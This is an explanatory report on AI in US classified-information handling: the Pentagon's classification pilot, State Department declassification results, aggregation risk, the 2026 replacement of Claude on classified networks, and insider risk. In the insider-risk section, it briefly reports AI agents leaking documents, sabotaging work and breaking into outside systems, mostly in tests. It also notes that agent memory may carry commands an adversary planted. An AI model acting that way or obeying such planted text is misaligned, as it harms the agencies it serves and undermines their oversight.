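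Far more people do derivative classification, which means applying an existing classification decision, than original classification. An engineer who mentions a radar's range in a memo looks it up in the classification guide and marks the paragraph Secret. She needs a clearance and some training, but not the authority to make original classification decisions.

She can't release the information, even if all her colleagues agree that the radar is obsolete. Under the order, only the official who made the original decision, that person's successor or supervisor, and people with written authority from the agency can declassify it. Pentagon policy also requires a record of who authorized each declassification, as the department's inspector general, DoD OIG (2025), pointed out in a review that followed the Defense Secretary's reported use of a commercial messaging app for official business. Records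 of permanent historical value are automatically declassified after 25 years unless a reviewer finds a reason to exempt them, so agencies have to review enormous numbers of old documents.

Derivative classification is the easiest of these tasks to automate, because the software can apply a written rule and people can check the result against it. An official making an original decision must predict what a foreign government could do with the information, without a rule to look up.

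### The Pentagon's pilot

On October 5, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI tools that the Air Force developed. He gave the Air Force secretary 180 days, until April 3, 2027, to start a small deployment, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* that if the pilot succeeds, ACME will become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for all the Pentagon's original classification decisions.

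Feinberg could mean a searchable library of decisions officials have already made. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery, has built something similar for its staff by tagging the contents of its consolidated guide and putting them in an online portal, according to the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026). A library for the whole department would help an engineer whose two guides conflict, or whose only guide is ten years old.

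He could also mean that software will propose the original classification decisions. Since the order gives this authority to officials, software could not lawfully hold it, and an official would have to approve each proposal. This approval is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because an official who has approved 500 sensible proposals may not read the next one closely.

Even the modest version has risks. A mistake in a shared reference could affect every document that people mark from it, whereas a mistake in one program's guide now affects only that program. A spy who obtained the reference would also learn what the whole department wants to hide. Few people could lawfully read all of it if it covered special access programs, and Feinberg's published remarks do not make clear whether it will.

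The Air Force had asked companies for ideas in August. In that notice, officials called the current manual process "incompatible" with the volume and speed of modern information. They wrote that hundreds of officials with original classification authority rely on outdated software, which leads to high error rates and frequent over-classification, and they reported a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. In 2023, the Air Force had already hired Polysentry to build software that would tag documents with the correct markings, according to The Defense Post's *Polysentry Receives US Air Force AI Data Management Contract* (2023).

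Lawrence asked the Pentagon which AI models the pilot would use and whether it had concerns about using AI for this purpose, but the Pentagon did not immediately answer. The choice of model matters because an update to a commercial language model could change thousands of borderline decisions at once, while a simple classifier that sorts pages into "release" and "withhold" is easy to test and can stay unchanged for years.

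The latest news report is Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (November 24, 2026). Despite the headline, the Pentagon does not appear to have announced that the pilot has begun, named the models or published any accuracy figures.

### The State Department's cables

The best evidence on machine review comes from the State Department, which began testing it in October 2022 on old diplomatic cables. Cables suit the task because they have a uniform format, were electronic from the start, and include earlier years for which reviewers had already decided what to release. The department trained a classifier on the decisions about cables from 1995 and 1996, then tested it on more than 78,000 from 1997. The classifier agreed with human reviewers on 97–99% of them, according to FedScoop's *How the State Department used AI and machine learning*,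 an article sponsored by Microsoft.

The software scores each cable from 0 to 1, with higher scores for cables that look more like the ones reviewers withheld. In the review of cables from 1998, the department marked cables that scored below 0.10 for release and those that scored above 0.90 for withholding. People reviewed the rest, along with every cable marked for withholding and a random sample of those marked for release. The department then retrained the software on the corrections and ran it again. The table gives the results from *Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests* (Stehle, Gersch and colleagues, 2024).

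| | First run | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Software chose release | 60% | 91% |
| Software chose to withhold | 1% | 1% |
| Software unsure | 39% | 8% |
| Reviewers agreed with release | 99.9% of 1,587 checked | 99.5% of 2,037 checked |
| Reviewers agreed with withholding | 86.9% of 1,427 checked | 58.1% of 405 checked |

People decided on 20% of the 121,536 cables and accepted the software's decision on the rest, which saved more than 80% of the usual reviewing time. Jeffery Charlston, who ran the review program, had earlier estimated the saving at over 60% after counting the data scientists' time. He also wrote for the American Historical Association (2023) that the first run had taken 20 minutes of computing. Federal News Network reported that the software cost about $400,000 to develop and train. By June 2024 it had reviewed 450,000 cables, according to the State Department's *AI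 Pilot Results* (2024).

The 99.5% agreement is a poor measure of how well the software finds sensitive cables, because the department withheld only 2% of the 1998 cables. Software that released every cable would have been right 98% of the time. The software released about 97,000 cables that nobody else reviewed, and if reviewers would have objected to 0.5% of them, about 490 should have stayed closed. People withheld about 2,400, so the software may have missed roughly one sensitive cable in six. This estimate is rough because it rests on about ten disagreements in the sample and assumes that the reviewers were right each time.

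Reviewers had misread the guidance, which is why the 58.1% figure in the table was far below the 85% that the department expected. On about 110 cables, they apparently wanted to release information that the rules protected and the software had correctly flagged. The department explained the policy to them again, which resolved the problem.

All these results come from the State Department itself, and no outside group appears to have rechecked them. They cover only the department's own secrets. The software had trouble with cables that contained another agency's information, and that agency had to decide whether to release it. The Pentagon's backlog will be harder because its pages are on paper, and Charlston calls scanning "expensive and problematic". The Public Interest Declassification Board reports that the CIA has also demonstrated declassification tools and that ARLIS, a university laboratory,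 is testing models on real data, but it gives no accuracy figures for either.

### What a small error rate means for 140 million pages

Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the 140 million pages, or 7 million, are sensitive, and that the tool misses 2% of those. It would release 140,000 sensitive pages. If it missed one in six, as the State Department's software may have done, it would release almost 1.2 million.

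Human reviewers would make mistakes too, though the Pentagon does not appear to have published how many. If they missed 4% of sensitive pages, they would release 280,000 of them, twice as many as the tool in the first example. They would also take much longer than the tool. The State Department's reviewers can process at most 8 million pages a year, according to Charlston, and would need 17.5 years to review the backlog at that pace. If people reviewed only 20% of the pages, as the department did with its cables, it would take 3.5 years.

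Spot checks would measure the tool's mistakes but correct few of them. If the tool released all 133 million harmless pages along with the 140,000 sensitive ones, about one released page in 950 would be sensitive. Checking a random 2.5% would mean reading 3.3 million pages to catch about 3,500 mistakes, and about 136,500 would be missed.

Software also tends to repeat its errors. A tired reviewer might miss a code name on one page and catch it on the next, while a tool that does not recognize the code name may release every page that contains it. Even when errors are independent, a secret is more likely to get out if it appears on many pages. If it appears on 50 pages and each has a 2% chance of being released by mistake, the chance that at least one is released is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

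Some mistakes are also more serious than others. Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, told Lawrence that most information probably isn't sensitive enough for a misclassification to be worrying. A sensible tool would therefore vary its cutoff according to the harm a mistake could cause. If *p* is the probability that a page is sensitive, *H* is the harm from releasing it wrongly and *R* is the cost of having a person review it, the tool should release the page without review only when *p* × *H* < *R*. If the harm is 10 times the cost of a review, the cutoff is 0.10. For a page that might identify an informant, the harm could be a million times the cost, which would make the cutoff one in a million. No one could test a tool well enough to trust a score that low, so people should read every page on such subjects.

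### The cost of keeping too much secret

An agency could reduce leaks by setting the tool to withhold anything doubtful, but the tool would then withhold more harmless pages too. If it withheld 3% of the 133 million harmless pages, about 4 million would stay secret, more than half the number of sensitive pages.

Feinberg wrote in his memo that incorrect classifications trap data in isolated systems and slow innovation. Wallin gave the example of a military coalition, where a label that is too high can keep information from allies who need it. An inflated label on a document can also spread to everything an AI agent writes after reading it.

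The public also loses when records stay classified. The Public Interest Declassification Board is still seeking the release of a 7,000-word summary of the intelligence that presidents received about al-Qaeda before the September 11 attacks, which happened more than two decades ago. The commission that investigated the attacks wanted its records released.

A tool that learns from past decisions can make overclassification worse. History Lab (2025), a research group at Columbia University, reports 93% accuracy in predicting whether officials had classified a document. Good Authority's *Here's what data science tells us about Hillary Clinton's emails* describes an earlier academic project that correctly identified 90% of the restricted cables among 918,083 from the 1970s. Both figures measure agreement with officials, so a tool with a perfect score would repeat any excessive caution on their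 part. History Lab also hopes to use its models to find documents that officials kept secret unnecessarily, which seems a better use of them. *The US government plans to use AI to help redact documents* (Dent, 2026) raises a similar concern that a plan to use AI on public-records requests could lead agencies to withhold even more.

### Harmless facts that reveal a secret together

Under the order, officials may classify a collection of unclassified facts only if the connection between the facts itself qualifies for classification. This is called classification by compilation.

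Three unclassified pages from a naval base could together suggest that a submarine will leave on the evening of May 8 for a three-month patrol. The first could be an order for 90 days of frozen food for 150 people, for delivery on May 6, the second a notice that a crane at Pier 4 will be out of use from May 9, and the third a request for a harbor pilot at Pier 4 on the evening of May 8.

A tool that scores each page separately would release all three pages in the submarine example, and so would most human reviewers. Comparing every page with every other is impractical for a large backlog. A backlog of 140 million pages contains about 10¹⁶ pairs, which would take more than 300 years to check at a million pairs a second, and checking pairs would not be enough for the submarine example, which requires combining three pages. Software could limit the work by comparing only pages about the same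 place or date, but it would still miss connections with information outside the backlog. For example, the food order might be harmless until a shipping company publishes its pilot schedule.

Wallin warned that faster declassification could speed up this "aggregate" effect, because an adversary would have more pieces to combine. The adversary can also use AI to combine them. However, compilation can become an excuse for withholding almost anything, since nearly every fact is part of some pattern. The order's requirement that the connection itself be damaging is therefore an important limit.

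A better test would check whether a release makes a particular secret easier to infer. For example, reviewers could give a capable model everything already public and ask when a submarine will sail, then add the pages they plan to release and ask again. If the model became much more likely to give the right answer, an official with original classification authority should decide whether to withhold some of the pages. The test would work only for secrets that someone had thought to ask about, and it would have to run on a classified network because the questions and answers are themselves sensitive.

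Language models can also combine facts without anyone releasing a new document. In *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain*, Ruiz and Sell (2024) describe TRACLM, a family of small models they trained for the Army on more than 4,300 public documents, such as regulations and field manuals. Because the documents were all unclassified, they thought it very unlikely that TRACLM would produce more highly classified content. But they warned that classification by compilation is "a risk associated with all LLMs" and asked other researchers to measure it.

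Ruiz and Sell offered no measurements of their own, and TRACLM was probably too weak to pose much danger, since its latest version could handle only about 3,000 words at a time. A current model that can search the web is far better at finding scattered facts and connecting them. A user who doesn't already know the secret may not be able to tell a correct inference from an invented one. If a model on an unclassified network worked out the submarine's departure date, its answer would be a spill, but probably nobody would report it, because every source would be public and none would have a classification marking.

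## Moving the Pentagon's classified work from Claude to other models

The Pentagon has not named the model used in its classification pilot, but it will eventually have to replace that model. In 2026 the department replaced a model across its classified networks, on a deadline and during a war with Iran.

Officials accessed Claude through Amazon's Top Secret cloud and Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, according to *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (Albergotti, 2026). In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, written the day before the Pentagon announced its ban, Amodei (2026) listed intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's uses. He promised that if the department dropped Claude, Anthropic would help move the work to another provider and keep its models available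 for as long as required.

### The order and its deadlines

On February 27, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic six months to hand over its services to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, put the order into effect on March 6 with a memo that CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* made public. She gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems, including those for nuclear weapons, missile defense and cyber warfare. Contractors also had 180 days to stop using the products on Pentagon work. Only Davies could grant an exemption, and only for a critical mission with no viable alternative.

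She also told officials to give priority to the most critical systems, according to The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). That order makes sense if Claude might sabotage a system, but not if the main danger is a faulty replacement. Engineers usually move unimportant work first, so that they find mistakes where they do little harm.

Davies warned of "potential catastrophic risks to the warfighter", yet her order let Claude keep running for up to six months. The Pentagon had little choice because, according to CBS News, no other company's model was on its classified systems at the time. On March 17 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products then in use for operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic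 Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). In April, ThePrint reported, a senior White House official told reporters that the administration wanted to bring in other vendors before removing Anthropic, so that military operations would not be left without a replacement.

The deadline slipped twice. Hegseth's six months would have ended on August 27 and Davies's 180 days on September 2, but on April 2 Davies issued a second, almost identical memo that restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to September 29. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports that the new memo no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". This was probably because Judge Lin had temporarily blocked one of the two designations a week earlier.

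The order then took months to pass down the hierarchy. The Air Force issued its own version, less than a page long, on May 21. The Air Force Research Laboratory notified contractors on July 9, when 98 of the 180 days had passed.

### What contractors had to report

The laboratory told contractors to find every use of Anthropic's products, report it through an online form by August 1, and remove the products by September 1. Some companies had received earlier notices, but those that first heard in July had 23 days to search their systems.

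Software companies build on each other's products, so a contractor may not know that it depends on Claude. For example, a logistics firm might buy a scheduling program whose maker sends some of the text to Claude. The Star quoted a warning that contractors may find it hard to prove their software contains no open-source code from Anthropic, and a prediction of "a flurry of waiver requests".

Contractors also received conflicting instructions, the law firm Mayer Brown wrote in July in Mondaq's *DoW’s Anthropic Ban Goes Live*. The clauses that implement the 2018 supply chain law generally require a company to make reasonable inquiries, report a covered use within three business days of finding it, and plan how to limit the risk, but each office wrote its own request. Some offices asked contractors only to tick a box, and Mayer Brown saw one form worded so badly that a contractor could arguably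 tick either box. Main contractors sent their subcontractors longer questionnaires, asking whether any supplier further down the supply chain used Claude and whether the company planned to adopt it later. Many of these questionnaires cited the False Statements Act, which makes it a crime to lie to the government.

Mayer Brown advised its clients to certify only what they had checked, and pointed out that the ban did not cover commercial work unrelated to Pentagon contracts. This was sound legal advice, but narrow answers to differently worded questions cannot be combined into a reliable list of where Claude was. The Pentagon does not appear to have published such a list, or said how many companies replied.

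### Minutes or 18 months

In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir described replacing one model with another as simple. A few weeks later Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters in an interview carried by Air Force Times that certifying a replacement system for military networks could take 12 to 18 months.

Both can be right, because they were describing different jobs. Once a model's weights are on the network, an administrator can load them in place of another model's in minutes. But Albergotti reported that language models usually make up only 10% to 20% of a custom Palantir application. The rest is software that prepares the model's input and uses its output, and its builders adjusted it to the model they were using.

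Suppose a program prompts Claude to answer YES or NO to whether each intercepted message mentions a ship, and Claude has always replied with only that word. If the new model writes "Yes, it mentions a tanker", the next program in the chain cannot read the answer. If a workflow has eight such steps and each still works 97% of the time after the switch, the whole workflow works only 78% of the time. Someone has to find and rewrite the faulty steps.

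Palantir's Maven had this problem on a large scale. It contained prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026). One of Reuters' sources said Palantir would have to install another model and rebuild parts of the software. Ordinary code written with Claude Code can run without Claude, but a prompt tuned to Claude may work badly with other models. The Air Force laboratory's notice covered "products or services provided by Anthropic", so it is unclear whether code written by Claude also had to be removed.

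Approvals take time because an authorization to operate covers one configuration. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that software changes in the department can be "excruciating" and that even installing Microsoft Office takes months.

Yet the main system moved faster than Saunders expected. In September Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the transition, said that all the Maven work had moved "months ago", so it took well under half a year. Palantir's platform may have kept its approval, leaving officials to review only the new component, or officials may have shortened the reviews and accepted more risk. The Pentagon has not said which, and the difference matters to anyone who wants to use this case as a model for another transition.

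### The steps of a handover

The table lists what a careful agency would do when replacing one AI system with another on a classified network. The last column gives what the public record shows about Claude's removal.

| Step | What the staff do | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inventory | List every program, workflow and supplier that uses the old model | Confirmed for contractors |
| 2. Labelling | Give each prompt, log, memory and index its classification level and compartments | General practice |
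| 3. Export | Copy prompts, workflows and agent memory into a form the new system can use | Partly confirmed, since Reuters reported that Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven |
| 4. Indexing | Rebuild vector indexes if the embedding model changes | General practice |
| 5. Testing | Give both models the same work and compare the results | Partly confirmed, with no published results |
| 6. Approval | Have an official review the new configuration and accept the risk | Reported as a requirement, with no details |
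| 7. Switching over | Move users in stages and keep the old model as a fallback | Confirmed in outline |
| 8. Credentials | Revoke the old system's passwords and keys | General practice |
| 9. Erasure | Destroy the old weights, caches and copies, after archiving official records | General practice |
| 10. Audit | Have someone outside the project check the work | Partly confirmed, since contractors had to certify their own compliance |

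For the first step, network logs are more reliable than questionnaires because they show which programs sent requests to the model. Staff should still use both, since a workflow that runs once a quarter may not appear in last month's logs.

Staff have to label material before copying any of it. A system prompt that tells a model which foreign units to watch for reveals the agency's interests, so it may be as secret as the reports the model reads. Notes in an agent's memory carry the label of whatever the agent had read when it wrote them. If staff export all the notes into one file, the high-water mark rule gives that file all their labels, and the new agent may be unable to share anything.

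Plain-text notes are easy to move, but not all of them should be moved. Some are workarounds for the old model's quirks, such as a reminder to ask twice for map coordinates. Others may contain a command that an adversary planted in a document the agent read. Staff should review the notes that affect an agent's actions and discard the rest. They also have to retrain any add-ons for the new model or do without them.

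The agency also needs the legal right to take its prompts with it. In September the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the federal government, issued a contract clause on language models. The clause gives the government broad rights over its own data and over custom work, and lets developers keep their underlying models, according to Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026). It applies to new solicitations from October 19, which was too late to cover the removal of Claude.

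#### Rebuilding the indexes

The embedding model that built a vector index is usually separate from the language model that writes the answers, so the index can stay if only the language model changes. If the embedding model changes too, staff have to rebuild the index, because two embedding models may give the same word entirely different numbers.

In a simplified example, each list has two numbers. The old model represents "destroyer" as (0.9, 0.1) and "tanker" as (0.1, 0.9), and the new model does the reverse. When an analyst searches the old index for destroyers, the new model turns her question into (0.1, 0.9). This has a cosine similarity of 1 with the stored vector for "tanker" and only 0.22 with the one for "destroyer", so the software returns reports about tankers without showing an error. Real lists have hundreds or thousands of numbers. If the two models' lists differ in length,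 the search fails outright, which is easier to notice.

At 1,000 passages a second, software would process 10 million passages for the new index in under three hours. To build it, the agency must still have the original text and an up-to-date label for every passage. Before anyone uses the index, testers should log in with limited clearances and try to retrieve documents they have no right to see.

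#### Testing the two models side by side

In June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). The Pentagon does not appear to have published how the testers compared them with Claude.

The best method is to give both models the same real tasks and study every case where they differ. Suppose that, of 1,000 questions, 920 are answered correctly by both models, 40 by only the new one, 30 by only the old one, and 10 by neither. The new model gets 96% right and the old one 95%. But two equally good models would produce a split at least as uneven as 40 to 30 more than a quarter of the time, so the test does not show that the new model is better. The 30 questions that only the old model got right are more useful than the overall scores, because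 staff can look for a pattern in them and warn users about it.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, gave the Pentagon and the intelligence chiefs 120 days, until October 3, to submit standard methods for testing high-security AI systems. An ordinary update needs the same testing, since it replaces one model with another. Pirate Wires describes an update that "crippled" AI systems at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and heightened the administration's fears about who controls the technology.

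#### Closing down the old system

Staff should revoke Claude's credentials before they erase anything. An agent's account still gives access to files after people stop using the agent, so staff should close the old accounts and give the new agents their own. Any forgotten program that still depends on Claude will then fail and show up in the logs while there is still time to move it. Waiting a few weeks before erasing the weights would catch most of these programs.

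Because Anthropic had no access to the installed Claude Gov, the credentials at issue belonged mainly to the agency, the hosts and the agents. The Pentagon does not appear to have said whether it destroyed the weights, logs or saved conversations, or whether anyone independent checked.

### How complete the move is

In June, Michael said the transition was about two-thirds complete, according to MeriTalk, and on September 10 he said it was about 90% complete. In October a spokesperson said the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", MeriTalk reported in *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. When Michael was asked on CNBC on November 20 whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he gave a narrower answer: "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

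The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, may explain the difference. In June it was using Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security flaws, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (2026). The White House memorandum allows agency heads to grant waivers of up to a year for such cases, so one granted in the summer of 2026 could run into the summer of 2027. Public statements do not make clear whether the NSA still uses the model.

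How well the replacements work is even less certain. In March an IT contractor told Reuters that Claude was the best model and that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Vincent reported that in September Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either. Neither offered measurements. The contractor was anonymous and spoke for people who had lost a tool they liked, while Michael had led the fight with Anthropic. The models also changed between March and September, so both accounts may have been true at the time.

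In *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in late October that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement for Claude. They are right that the department has not published evidence of one, but the reports they cite for its struggle to remove Claude date from March, before most of the work moved. Their article is a good reason to ask for test results, but it gives little reason to assume that the new models are failing.

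One official's complaint in September shows how easily people can blame the model for problems that have other causes. He told Vincent that he pays for Claude at home and gets as much done with it in 20 minutes as in four hours on government systems. But he faulted GenAI.mil, the unclassified portal, because he could not build agents there, connect it to his inbox or call it from other software, and a better model would not fix any of these problems.

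### The risks of haste

The move disrupted some work immediately. By March, staff were using programs such as Excel to do by hand some tasks that Claude had previously done, including searches of large datasets, an official told Reuters. Developers expected to lose the agents they had built to sift through data. Another senior official agreed that the developers were frustrated but said they should not have relied on a single tool.

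Errors are a less visible danger. Kahn, who studies automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's output too much), worried that the risk would rise in the early stages. People who have used Claude for months know which of its answers need a second look. They will keep checking for the mistakes Claude made, but the new model will make different ones.

A better model can make things worse for a while, as the numbers from the side-by-side test show. Suppose users catch 80% of the errors they have learned to expect and 40% of unfamiliar ones.

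| In 1,000 answers | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar errors | 50 | 10 |
| Unfamiliar errors | 0 | 30 |
| Total errors | 50 | 40 |
| Errors that users miss | 10 | 20 |

The new model makes fewer mistakes, but twice as many get past the users. The catch rates are invented, and the gap should close as users get used to the new model. But in March the military was processing roughly 1,000 potential targets a day, retired admiral Mark Montgomery told CBS News, and could not easily slow down while analysts adjusted.

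Kahn told Scientific American that Claude worked more like a chatbot than an independent agent on the classified networks, and had no connection to weapons. A person still had to act on its answers, which may limit the harm a mistake could do. Moving a system whose agents send messages and change files on their own would be more dangerous and need much more testing.

### The risks of delay

Some people delayed the switch because they thought the dispute would end. One Pentagon technologist said that staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build workflows. The chief information officer of another federal agency planned to do the same, expecting a settlement before the deadline. Any workflows they added in the meantime would have to be rebuilt later.

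Their bet made some sense because a court could still reverse the ban. On November 18 the government asked the D.C. Circuit to deny Anthropic's request for a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Contractors faced the same choice between switching suppliers for good and keeping a quick way back. An agency can do both if it archives the old prompts, settings and test questions under their proper labels. It could then reinstall Claude, or a successor, without starting again, and could also use the test questions to judge the next supplier.

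Delay also prolongs dependence on one company. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) describes how defense leaders realized that Anthropic had become indispensable and that they might lose access to it. In May Michael said the military had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and would never again rely on one AI provider (Defense One, *Pentagon will 'never again' rely on a single AI provider, official says*, 2026). He later called this reliance a mistake even apart from the dispute, because the sole supplier might have fallen behind its competitors. The risk of depending on one supplier is the Pentagon's most persuasive argument, and it would have justified adding suppliers in 2025 without banning Anthropic in 2026.

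### Several models on one platform

Having several models reduces the risk of losing service only if they can fail separately. Suppose each developer has a 10% chance of becoming unavailable in a given year, and the platform that runs the models has a 3% chance. With one model, the agency has a 12.7% chance of losing service. A second model that is tested and ready cuts this to 4.0%, but a third cuts it only to 3.1%, because almost all the remaining risk comes from the platform.

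In March the Pentagon reportedly made Maven a "program of record", which makes it easier for the whole military to adopt, according to Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026). Toh and Mullins note that Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to the military, although taxpayers paid for its development. Officials can now replace the models inside Maven quite quickly, but replacing Maven itself would mean moving the data, the permissions and the other 80% to 90% of each application.

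The Pentagon still faces supplier restrictions after changing suppliers. OpenAI says its contracts with the department rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The first two closely resemble the limits that led the Pentagon to expel Anthropic. Michael said on CNBC that Anthropic's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. But Amodei wrote in February that there were only two exceptions, and that to his knowledge neither had held up the military's use of Claude. Michael may have been referring to restrictions that Anthropic had since agreed to drop.

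The White House memorandum is meant to settle such disputes in advance. It directs agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or secretly alter an AI system that the military relies on. It also directs them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy. Claude Gov already met the technical part of this requirement, since Anthropic could not access it. OpenAI's cloud arrangement, as announced, seems to meet it less well, because the company's safety software could block a request.

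Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, told Breaking Defense that the policy will matter only if officials write it into individual contracts. Those contracts could also require a supplier to keep its model running for a fixed period after the contract ends, and to return the agency's prompts, workflows and logs in a form that others can read. Anthropic voluntarily offered to keep its model running, but an agency that has quarreled with its supplier may not get the same offer.

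## Insider risk from people and from AI agents

Insider risk is the danger that someone with legitimate access to an agency's secrets will leak or damage something, deliberately or by mistake. Changing suppliers does not remove this risk. An AI agent that reads files and sends messages has legitimate access too. In 2025 and 2026, researchers and companies reported agents leaking documents, sabotaging work and breaking into outside systems, mostly during tests.

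### An airman who could read everything

Jack Teixeira maintained classified computers for an intelligence wing of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. The job came with an account on JWICS, the Top Secret network. He used it to run hundreds of searches that had nothing to do with his duties, according to *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Massachusetts. From early 2022 he posted what he found on the chat platform Discord. At first he paraphrased the documents, and from about January 2023 he posted photographs of them. FBI agents arrested him that April, and in November 2024 a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

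Access limits should have stopped Jack Teixeira at his first search. The Air Force Inspector General's *Report of Investigation* (2023) found that many people in his unit thought a Top Secret clearance and a JWICS account entitled them to read anything on the network. Computer specialists need access to a system to repair it, but they do not need to read the intelligence stored there. The unit made matters worse by inviting its technicians to weekly intelligence briefings to show them why their work mattered.

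Monitoring should have caught what the access limits missed, and colleagues did notice warning signs. They saw him reading intelligence in the summer of 2022 and copying something onto a sticky note on September 15. At a briefing in October, he cited secrets he had no reason to know, and in January 2023 he was seen reading intelligence again. Supervisors twice ordered him to stop. But three people who knew they had to tell security officials deliberately withheld the full story, and some in the unit feared that the officials might "overreact". The FBI arrested him 210 days after the sticky note incident. A proper report that September would probably have ended his access before he posted any photographs.

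Automated monitoring could also have helped, but nobody tracked what the night shift printed. Technicians sometimes worked alone for hours. Defense One (2023) reported that the Air Force later disciplined 15 people.

A single automated alert would not have been enough. Suppose a network has 100,000 users, 10 of them leakers, and an alarm flags 90% of the leakers and 1% of everyone else. It flags 9 leakers and about 1,000 innocent people, so fewer than 1 in 100 alerts identifies a leaker. Requiring a second, independent signal of the same accuracy, such as a colleague's report, leaves about 8 leakers and 10 innocent people. An Air Force office combines such signals, but it can use only those that units send it.

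### What an assistant changes

Teixeira had to find and read documents himself. At 15 minutes a report, a person can get through 32 reports in an eight-hour shift. If an agent opens 50 reports to answer each broad question, 20 questions would cover 1,000 reports, about thirty times as many with fewer searches. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why security staff should count the documents an assistant opens as well as the searches a user makes.

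An assistant also rewrites the material for the leaker, so software that looks for copied passages will miss the leak. The leaker can also leave out the label that the host's software added.

The same assistant could have made Teixeira easier to stop. A filter that checks assignments as well as clearances would have returned no intelligence to him, because he was a technician with no intelligence assignment. The log would also have recorded, in plain language, a computer specialist asking about troop locations. Both safeguards depend on the agency recording who needs what and acting on the warnings, which Teixeira's unit failed to do. Neither would stop a technician who can copy the index or the logs directly.

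### Pasting documents into a public chatbot

Most insiders who expose protected text mean no harm. Politico's *Trump's acting cyber chief uploaded sensitive files* (2026) cites four anonymous officials who said that Madhu Gottumukkala uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT in the summer of 2025. Gottumukkala was then acting head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect federal networks from hackers. None of the documents was classified, but some were marked "for official use only".

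The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent, blocked ChatGPT for other employees at the time, but Gottumukkala had asked for an exception. Sensors flagged his uploads several times in the first week of August, and senior officials reviewed the possible damage. Politico could not establish what they concluded. CISA said that he had permission, that his use was "short-term and limited", and that he last used ChatGPT in mid-July, which conflicts with the August dates officials gave. In February, Senator Grassley (2026) asked him to list the uploaded files and say whether anyone had asked OpenAI to remove them.

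Politico wrote that OpenAI can use anything uploaded to the public version to help answer other people's questions. That could happen only if OpenAI trained a later model on the conversation, since users don't otherwise share context. The more certain exposure is that the files were on a company's servers, outside the government's control.

The alerts worked but could not bring the files back. Exempting one senior official also removed the block where it would have done the most good, since senior people handle more sensitive material than most.

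An air gap makes this mistake harder with classified text, because a user on SIPRNet cannot paste into a website. The user can still retype a paragraph on another computer. An approved assistant on the classified network reduces the temptation to do so, which is a good security reason to install one. The department's own chatbot, DHSChat, does the same for unclassified work by keeping employees' entries on federal networks.

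### Stealing weights that contain secrets

Stealing the weights of a model trained on classified files can expose more than stealing a single document, because the thief gets whatever the model memorized from all of the files. The thief can also query the copy for years without leaving an entry in the owner's logs.

The usual starting point for protecting model weights is a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, which warned that a thief could abuse a stolen model almost without restraint. The report identifies 38 distinct attack methods and defines five security levels, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professional hackers looking for easy targets, and level 3 criminal gangs and insiders. Level 4 should stop most operations by the leading state hackers,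 and level 5 should also stop their top-priority operations. A model that holds a government's secrets belongs at level 5, because a foreign intelligence service may recruit an insider.

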